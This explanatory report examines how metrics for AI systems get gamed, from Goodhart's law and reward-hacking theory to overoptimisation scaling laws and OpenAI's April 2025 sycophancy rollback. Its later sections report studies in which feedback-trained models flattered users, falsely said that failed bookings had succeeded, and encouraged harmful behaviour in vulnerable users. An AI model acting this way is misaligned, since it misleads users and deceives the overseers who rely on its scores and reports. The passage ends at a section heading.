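# Anti-gameability provisions in metrics for AI systems: how to keep a measure of user experience from being gamed

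## What does it mean to game a metric for an AI system?

The people who build, buy, rank and regulate AI systems judge them largely by numbers, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, the average rating users give it, or the minutes they spend in the app. Each number stands in for something harder to observe, like whether an assistant helps the person using it. Sometimes the number rises without any improvement in what it stands for, which is usually called gaming. An *anti-gameability provision* is a rule in a metric's definition that makes gaming harder or less rewarding. Measures of user experience badly need such rules because they depend on people's reactions, which the product being evaluated shapes.

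In this report, a *quality* is whatever the evaluator cares about, and usually nobody can observe it directly. A *metric* is a rule that turns observations into a score standing for that quality. A metric becomes a *target* once its score determines how training changes a model, whether a company releases it, where it ranks, or whether it complies with a law. *Gaming* means raising the score in ways that do not raise the quality, whether or not anyone intends it. The *evaluated system* is the AI model together with the product around it, since users encounter both at once.

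Suppose a user has told an assistant about a nut allergy, and an evaluator wants to measure whether the assistant takes the allergy into account when it matters. With a *recall measure*, the evaluator asks the assistant what the user is allergic to and grades the answer. With an *action measure*, the evaluator asks the assistant to order dinner and checks the order for nuts. A developer could raise the recall score to 100% by having the product save the line "allergy: nuts" and display it on request. But if the part of the product that places orders never reads that line, the user is no safer than before.

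Psychologists have long worried about the gap between a test and what it tests. Their term *construct validity* means the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for large language models. The paper splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The phenomenon is a quality in the sense above, and it makes sense here to count both the task and the scoring rule as the metric, since a developer can game either. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 47.8% of the definitions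 they gave for their phenomena were contested.

A metric can be wrong from the day someone writes it, even if nobody games it. Gaming happens later, when people or training procedures start optimizing for the score.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation, and many adopted money supply growth as an intermediate target because past data showed a stable relationship between money and national income. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate the British relationship. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that it broke down within a couple of years. He attributes this to a 1971 reform that encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They bid interest rates on large deposits so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking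 out a bank loan and depositing the money again. Every such loop added to the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, but the increase gave no information about spending. A narrower measure, which the Bank had not preferred, kept its old relationship with the economy. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

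At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He calls it a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an encyclopedia entry that a blog later reposted (centralbankonline, *Goodhart's law*, 2018). His wording has varied. In the 1997 memoir, the regularity "will collapse" once a government relies on it, but Goodhart (2006), an article on European monetary union, uses "tend to" again.

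Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. He presented an earlier version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's conference. The reprint, Campbell (2011), states what he considers two pessimistic laws in one sentence: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he writes, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and "the more apt" to distort and corrupt the process it should monitor.

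Campbell's police example shows why he wanted both. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also harm the justice system, as well as the rate's accuracy, by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test, then argued that improving scores on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

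The most quoted version is from 1997, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the spread of audit in British universities, in an article that its publisher put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). She credited the idea to a chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin, who had named it after Goodhart. Her own example was the examination. The more everybody expects a good result, the less anyone can learn from the result about the differences between students.

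These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship that stops predicting, which can happen without wrongdoing. The borrowers in his example wanted an interest margin and weren't trying to influence the Bank's statistics. Campbell's is about people under pressure, which damages the activity as well as the number, and increasingly so the more the indicator is used. Strathern's applies to any measure and doesn't specify a degree or cause. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes much the same distinction between Campbell, who looked at participants exploiting a metric, and Goodhart, who looked at inferences that fail when the rules change.

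Read literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong, and Goodhart's may be too. The blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* on unintendedconsequenc.es quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Places where people washed their hands more had less infectious disease. Governments then pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands, and the relationship held. It seems to have held because hand-washing itself prevents disease, so it is hard to increase hand-washing without reducing disease. Designers of metrics for AI systems would likewise want a metric that is as hard as possible to raise without improving the outcome it stands for.

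### Three routes to a gamed score

Manheim writes that employees almost always study the system that scores them and work around its purpose "intentionally or unintentionally". With AI systems, more of this is unintentional, because much of the optimization happens without a person making any decision about the score. A score can stop reflecting the quality it is meant to measure in at least three ways.

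Training can shape the model towards the metric. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. In deep learning, then, a measure is the target by definition. If the cost function reflects how much human raters liked an answer, training moves the model towards whatever raters like. If they like flattery, training moves the model towards flattery, even if no engineer wanted it to.

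Developers can also select by the metric, testing several versions of a product and shipping the one that scores best. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes this for A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the company compares the results. If the score is the rate at which users click on a suggested action, and the versions differ in the length of their answers, the longer version will tend to win. The post argues from engineering practice, not from an experiment, but this can happen even in an honest test if the score responds to length. Over a year of such tests, the product becomes wordy without anyone having intended it. For this reason Spielman (2024), writing about the measurement of search at Microsoft, wants evaluators to ask what a metric would encourage once it becomes a goal, alongside the usual questions about sensitivity and validity.

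Selection also happens outside the company, on public leaderboards where researchers compete to have their systems ranked highest by score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten models from a leaderboard for systems that answer questions and explain their answers. The automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of quality, and the more often researchers had used a score, the less informative it was.

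Choosing which results to report works the same way as choosing which version to ship. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case from the 2000s, when English hospitals had targets for emergency department waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were. The body that set the target may not want to find the discrepancy either. Goodhart notes in his encyclopedia entry that authorities often want to show that their targets have been met, and can hold back when they see manipulation.

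Finally, designers can game a metric by changing the interface without changing the model. They can ask for a rating only after a task has gone well, make the thumbs-down button hard to find, or start the next video automatically and count the minutes it plays. The more manipulative of these designs are called *dark patterns*, and a click on a site that uses them is weak evidence of what the visitor wanted. A study that Thomas and Uminsky cite looked at about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, more often on the popular sites.

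It matters how a metric can be gamed, because a defence against one method may not work against another. Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but it doesn't stop the developer from asking users for ratings only when they are likely to be happy.

### What measures of user experience stand in for

For decades, researchers studied how people used software by watching where they clicked, how they moved through the menus, and whether they finished. *HARP* (2026), which presents a platform for research on people and AI, observes that many of these measures become less informative when the interface is a conversation. Researchers are then often left with transcripts and surveys taken after the task. The measures now in use fall roughly into four kinds.

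**Ratings and preferences** record what people say about a system, through stars, satisfaction scores, or choices between two answers. They stand in for whether the system served the person well, but they directly measure the person's impression. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, warns that such subjective metrics may test only how users perceive a system, not how they rely on it. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others in which users found one of two decision-support systems more helpful and trusted it more, but did significantly better work with the other.

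**Engagement** covers clicks, time spent, return visits, and how often users accept a suggestion. It is used as a proxy for value to the user, on the shaky assumption that people come back to what is good for them. A product team would normally report a high acceptance rate as a success, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, lists acceptance rates among the measures that indicate a system is unduly influencing its users or that they rely on it too much. The rate alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because a user who accepts only good advice looks the same as one who accepts everything until some of the advice is bad.

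**Tests of understanding** check what the user knows about the system or its output, as a proxy for the user's ability to oversee it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested a graphical display meant to help people follow what an AI coding agent had built for them. Participants took a nine-question comprehension test worth 23 points. The main result was their score on the 16 points that concerned features they had asked for. The study treated *self-reports*, meaning participants' own ratings and accounts of the experience, as exploratory. This is sensible, because people who feel they understand the code may not. But a person can answer questions about a program correctly and still miss a fault in it.

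Measures of behaviour in tasks, which record what people do and how it turns out, come closest to the quality being measured, though they need care. Engineers of a product that generates apps, writing for USENIX, the computing association, say the most honest signal is a user discarding a generated version and returning to an earlier one. Users may be polite in a survey, but they rarely throw away their own work to be nice. The engineers acknowledge that such reversals show only frustration strong enough to act on.

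*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a more elaborate design. A person makes a judgement, sees an AI recommendation that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then makes a final judgement. When the recommendation is wrong, the change between the two judgements shows how much it harmed the person's judgement. But a person who ignores all advice would score very well on those trials and gain nothing from the AI on the others. The paper therefore requires researchers to report both how much performance people keep when the advice is bad and how much they gain from the AI under normal conditions.

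*How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) gives some idea of how common each kind of measure is for interfaces that explain AI decisions. Of the publications it surveyed, 60.4% measured desired properties of the system, a mixed group that includes trust and satisfaction as well as effectiveness, while 35.8% measured understanding and 30.2% measured users' ability to act. A study can use several kinds. For example, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) had participants explain aloud what an AI agent had done and why, gave them a questionnaire, and logged their activity, including how many problems they found and fixed.

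### Anti-gameability provisions

Choosing well among these measures helps, but any of them can become a target, and a provision should then help its definition withstand the pressure. Manheim discusses several general strategies, including keeping the metric secret, randomising it, using several metrics together, and specifying the metric only after the fact. He also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a metric, how people would game it.

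Two provisions are central for measures of user experience:

- **Measure during the core task.** The *core task* is the one the person came to do, as opposed to one that an evaluator sets up to test the quality. The evaluator takes the score from the real work while it is going on.
- **Require an action where a weaker metric would accept recall.** If a person or a system could pass by stating or recognising the right thing, the evaluator changes the metric so that passing means doing the right thing.

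The core-task provision is close to what psychologists call ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real settings. Tests that meet it are still rare in AI evaluation. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks they studied used complete real-world tasks.

The two provisions are independent, as the allergy example shows. An evaluator who opens a test session and asks the assistant to name the allergy meets neither. One who stages a dinner order in the same session measures an action, but not during the core task, because no user is trying to get dinner. If the assistant names the allergy while a real user is ordering dinner, and the evaluator scores only that reply, the measurement happens during the core task but still tests recall. To meet both provisions, the evaluator checks the meals that users order through the assistant in ordinary use.

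That is much closer to hand-washing, since the obvious way to keep nuts out of the order is to take account of the allergy. But an assistant that orders plain rice for everyone would also pass, so the evaluator has to check that the user got a dinner worth ordering.

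## Why does a measure stop tracking quality once it is optimised?

Most scores for AI systems are easier to raise than the quality they are meant to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a metric breaks its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but they don't all make the product worse, and they need different remedies.

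### Four mechanisms

In the regressional mechanism, picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tries fifty versions of an assistant on small groups of users and picks the version with the highest average rating. That version is probably good, but its group probably also included some unusually generous raters, so the rating drops when the company ships it to everyone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the most basic of the four and say that no inexact metric can avoid it.

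The extremal mechanism appears when optimisation pushes a system into a range where nobody has checked the metric. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, because very short ones leave things out. A model trained to please raters can pick up the rule that longer is always better, and keep lengthening its answers past the point where anyone wants to read them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and mention that they had seen this happen in other experiments. Sometimes the evaluator has fitted too crude a rule to ordinary cases. In other cases the relationship between the metric and quality itself changes at the extremes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the extremal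 mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

In the causal mechanism, the measure really did correlate with quality, but someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't improve quality. For example, satisfied users tend to come back, so return visits correlate with satisfaction. If the company sends everyone a daily reminder, return visits go up and satisfaction doesn't. This can happen even if the company understood the original relationship perfectly, because its own action changed that relationship. The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene, whereas luck and extremes can spoil a metric even when the company only chooses among existing versions.

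Finally, in the adversarial mechanism, people may game a metric to serve their own goals. Restaurants on a review platform can pay for favourable reviews, and the developer of an assistant could offer free credits for five-star ratings in an app store. This mechanism works through any of the other three, since someone trying to beat a metric can exploit its errors, push it to extremes or manipulate it directly.

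That overlap is one reason a blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. The post also questions whether Goodhart's original law was about the regressional mechanism. Both objections seem fair. In the regressional case, the relationship between the measure and quality does not collapse, and the company has only read too much into a high score. The regressional effect is still worth calculating, because it shows how far quality can be expected to fall short of the score when nobody games the measure.

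### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a system's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If an evaluator knows only that a system scored 3, its expected quality is 1.5, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

When the two variances differ, the general formula is

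expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error had variance 3, a score of 3 would imply an expected quality of only 0.75.

An evaluator who takes the score of 3 as the system's quality expects twice what users will get. Decision theorists call this disappointment the "optimizer's curse", and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects it to the regressional mechanism. The system itself has not become worse. A higher score still means higher expected quality (a system that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1), so the evaluator was right to pick the system that scored 3, and halving every score would correct the overestimate.

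The problem gets a little worse if the errors differ in size. Suppose the evaluator tested one system on few users, so that its error has variance 3, and another on many, with variance 1. A score of 3 for the first implies a quality of 0.75, and a score of 2 for the second implies 1, so the top scorer is the wrong choice. Here too the evaluator can correct the problem statistically, by testing on more users or discounting the noisier score more heavily.

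These results assume that errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how often extreme errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The error in minutes of use plausibly has a long tail, because a few people leave the app open overnight. The very highest totals may therefore contain hardly any actual use, and a company that picks the product with the most minutes may pick the one that people most often leave open when they aren't using it.

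### How quality falls

If the chance errors in a score are normally distributed, they never lower quality by themselves. For quality to fall, a person or an optimisation process has to spend effort on raising the score instead of improving the product.

Suppose a product team has an amount of effort *B*, say ten weeks of work. It spends *q* weeks making the assistant more useful and *g* weeks on gaming, for instance on flattering phrases, or on working out when users are in the mood to give five stars. The score is

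2√q + 2a√g.

Because of the square roots, each extra week adds less than the one before. The number *a* sets how much gaming raises the score compared with the same amount of real improvement. At *a* = 2, the first week of gaming adds twice as much to the score as the first week of real improvement, but quality depends only on *q*.

To get the highest score, the team should divide its time so that a little more effort would add the same amount in either place. Otherwise it could gain by moving some. The return on a little more effort is 1/√q for improvement and a/√g for gaming. Setting these equal gives g = a²q, and because q + g = B, the best split is q = B/(1 + a²). With ten weeks to spend, this gives:

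| How well gaming pays (*a*) | Weeks on quality (*q*) | Weeks on gaming (*g*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 |

If the evaluator adds a provision that lowers *a* from 2 to 0.5, the team still games the metric for two weeks out of ten. With these square roots, it will always game a little as long as *a* is above zero, because the first hour of gaming raises the metric more than the last hour of honest work. But a provision can work very well without making gaming impossible, and this one raises the time the team spends on quality from two weeks to eight.

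The score, meanwhile, has halved. A manager who watches only the dashboard will think the product got worse the month the new rule came in, and may want to drop the rule. High scores can also mislead a buyer. When *a* is 2, a team that refuses to game the measure scores 6.3, while its competitor scores 14.1 with a fifth of the work on quality.

The split between gaming and improvement depends on how rewarding each is relative to the other, so halving the rewards of both leaves it unchanged. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of people who have to clear a pass mark. In that model, the pattern of behaviour depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of manipulation and improvement, and moving the pass mark changes only who chooses which. People close to the mark choose manipulation, which takes less effort but might fail, over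 improvement, which is certain to work. A certificate for AI products with a single pass mark would presumably tempt the makers of products that almost qualify to game it.

This arithmetic is simplified, mainly because it assumes a fixed budget. A trick that takes an afternoon displaces almost no real work, so the score becomes misleading while the product stays as good as it was. Some gaming also hurts users directly, as flattery does when someone needs to hear that their plan is bad, and then quality falls further than the table suggests. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index that accounts for such harm by measuring the largest gain in the metric that a participant can get per unit of welfare lost. The index was designed for organisations that train a model together without pooling their data, but an evaluator of user experience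 could estimate something similar by paying a team to game the metric.

### When part of the job goes unmeasured

The team in the example games the metric knowingly, but quality can fall just as far when everyone works honestly if the metric covers only part of the job.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in employment contracts. An employer pays a worker a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results, and the worker divides limited attention among several tasks. In one example, a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns the most by putting all their attention into finishing on time, so they neglect the rest. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured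 part, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

Economists usually explain fixed wages by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. It does assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because up to a point they like working, and that they will divide this work as the employer asks. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure the activities competing for someone's attention, the weaker the incentive for any one activity should be. They cite evidence from the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of hiring independent agents, when managers found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the theory, though it could have other explanations.

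A customer-service assistant scored on how quickly it closes conversations is in the same position as the contractor. Its advice can get worse without anyone cheating if the developers spend their time on speed instead. An evaluator can encourage work on the neglected task by rewarding it directly, which requires measuring it, or by reducing the reward for the competing task. So an evaluator who can't measure the quality of advice should put less weight on speed, unless the two tasks help each other. For example, if developers speed up answers by cutting padding, which also makes them clearer, rewarding speed does less harm and may even improve the advice.

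The fixed wage is harder to apply to model training, because a product team may keep doing good work without a bonus, but a model that gets no reward for anything has nothing to learn from. The nearest equivalent is to stop training against the metric early.

### Making improvement pay better than gaming

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can keep incentives strong and still get the right kind of effort. They object to treating every attempt to raise a score as gaming, since a student who studies for an exam is also trying to raise one. A score that nobody's behaviour could affect would end gaming, but it would also give nobody a reason to improve.

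Their main example is a class with a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to the student's performance on both. An hour of cheating adds 3 units on the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 on the homework only. If the grade depended on the test alone, the student would cheat, and if it depended on homework alone, the student would copy. But matching the effect of one hour of studying on both would take two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or an hour and twenty minutes in total. When both count, studying can therefore be the best use of time, even though it is a slower way to raise either mark alone.

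If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the student's best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. At 80%, the student goes back to cheating on the test. If cheating and copying were each worth 5 units an hour, together they could match the marks from an hour of studying in 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards better marks could get the student to study.

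Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. An evaluator can induce the desired kinds of effort unless people can swap them for other kinds that do at least as well on every measured feature and take less effort in total. If any rule that rewards better features can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects the features and that people respond optimally to the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the rule.

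So two flawed metrics can resist gaming together even if neither could alone, provided that real improvement raises both and each trick raises only one. With the dinner-ordering assistant, flattery may raise the satisfaction ratings and ordering plain rice for everyone would improve the safety record, but only a good dinner without nuts does well on both. The protection disappears if a single trick raises both scores, such as quietly steering users with complicated diets to another product.

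Repeated measurement can help as well. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version of the model by Harris and others with several rounds, in which real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming doesn't. This lets the evaluator induce a wider range of good behaviour. For example, a company would have to keep buying reviews but would only have to repair a feature once. The advantage is only partial for AI systems, because flattery learned in training also persists until someone trains it out.

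### Can a metric be impossible to game?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a metric could rule out gaming altogether, rather than just make it less attractive. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, receives rewards and learns to get more of them. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The true reward function corresponds to quality, and a proxy reward function corresponds to the metric. They call the pair *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

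"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. Roughly, a metric can safely leave things out as long as their combined importance doesn't exceed that of any single thing it includes.

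This works only because the robot has so few options. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two such sums that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls. A policy that can change slightly in every direction can change in that one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because they can still change in this way.

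With a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward in the gaps between policies without reversing any ranking. Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a set, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. If each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation, the policies must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so any two rewards either rank the policies identically, rank them in opposite orders, or include one that ranks them all equal. The same paper also derives the result about all policies as a special case of a more general theory, which strengthens the case for that result.

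The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A conversation fits these assumptions only if the "situation" includes everything said so far, because an answer that was welcome the first time may annoy the user the third time. The definition is also "arguably too strict", in the paper's words. It counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about behaviour that the system would never find in practice. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and others deliberately built flawed proxies for several environments and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

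*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition of hackability that seems more useful to an evaluator. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than some reference policy on the true reward. For a product, the reference could be the version people already use. An evaluator would then check whether optimising for the metric has left users worse off than before, a test that an imperfect metric can pass.

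### How far optimisation can go

If almost no metric is immune to gaming, the options, according to Skalse and colleagues, are to limit what the system can do, limit how much anyone optimises, or stop optimising a reward. How much optimisation is too much depends on the case, and Gao and colleagues measured it for language models in 2022.

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model against its predictions. Gao and colleagues studied this process with a large reward model in place of human judges, because checking the result at every stage would have taken an enormous number of human judgements. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, produced 100,000 comparisons between answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised models from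 the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n*, where the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Under both, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd),

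where *d* is the distance that optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started (the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. After fitting it to data with *n* up to 1,000, they used it to predict the results up to 60,000, and it held. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

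Gao and colleagues link the α term to the regressional mechanism, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the β term, and so the fall in the gold score, mostly to the extremal mechanism, as answers move away from the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more data both gave higher gold scores. Larger language models started out better and gained less, but over-optimised no more than smaller ones. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model during optimisation should delay the fall.

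Later work has mostly confirmed the curve and extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits some newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Lengthening answers is the most obvious way to game the measure, but correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

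*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, it found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (a plain logarithm fitted almost as well). The experiments ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase over which the square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40%. Making a metric safer to optimise by collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore takes a very large number of them.

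These curves should be applied to user experience with caution, for two reasons. First, Gao and colleagues judged their models, from the GPT-3 series, too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can. Models have become far more capable since. Second, their gold score, like that of Aouad and colleagues, came from a model, so the experiments leave out the errors of real people. Human raters sometimes choose something that only looks like what they wanted. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

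## How have AI systems raised user-experience scores without serving users better?

Real users also reward responses that only look good. In the best-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

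OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Similarly, the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example cheats when the test counts for too much.

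Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, though none of the tests that decided releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the other results, a decision it later described as wrong.

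The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the training had just pushed the model towards better ratings. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied such a signal alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already safety-trained by its developer, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the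 ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. A real user who was told that the flight was booked would give a thumbs-up that day and discover later that there was no ticket.

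In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as drugs or violence, and some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This harm is hard to find by sampling, because an evaluator who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2%.

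Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, mixing safety data into the training and using other models to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The simulation made some of this easy because its descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real users rarely say that about themselves. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting. They argue, I think rightly, that a small minority of users who rate this way is enough for the problem to appear.

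Experiments suggest that it isn't rare for people to give higher ratings to an AI system that serves them worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracked satisfaction and willingness to return would have concluded that the sycophantic model was the better product.

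In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, a study with 3,285 participants, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that talking about politics with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed these chatbots more than ones that disagreed with them, and tended to see the sycophantic ones as unbiased.

Neither experiment proves that the users were worse off. Some of the people in conflicts were presumably in the right, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled. But the ratings can't show whether users were worse off, since people rated the model that agreed with them higher either way.

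### Convincing an evaluator

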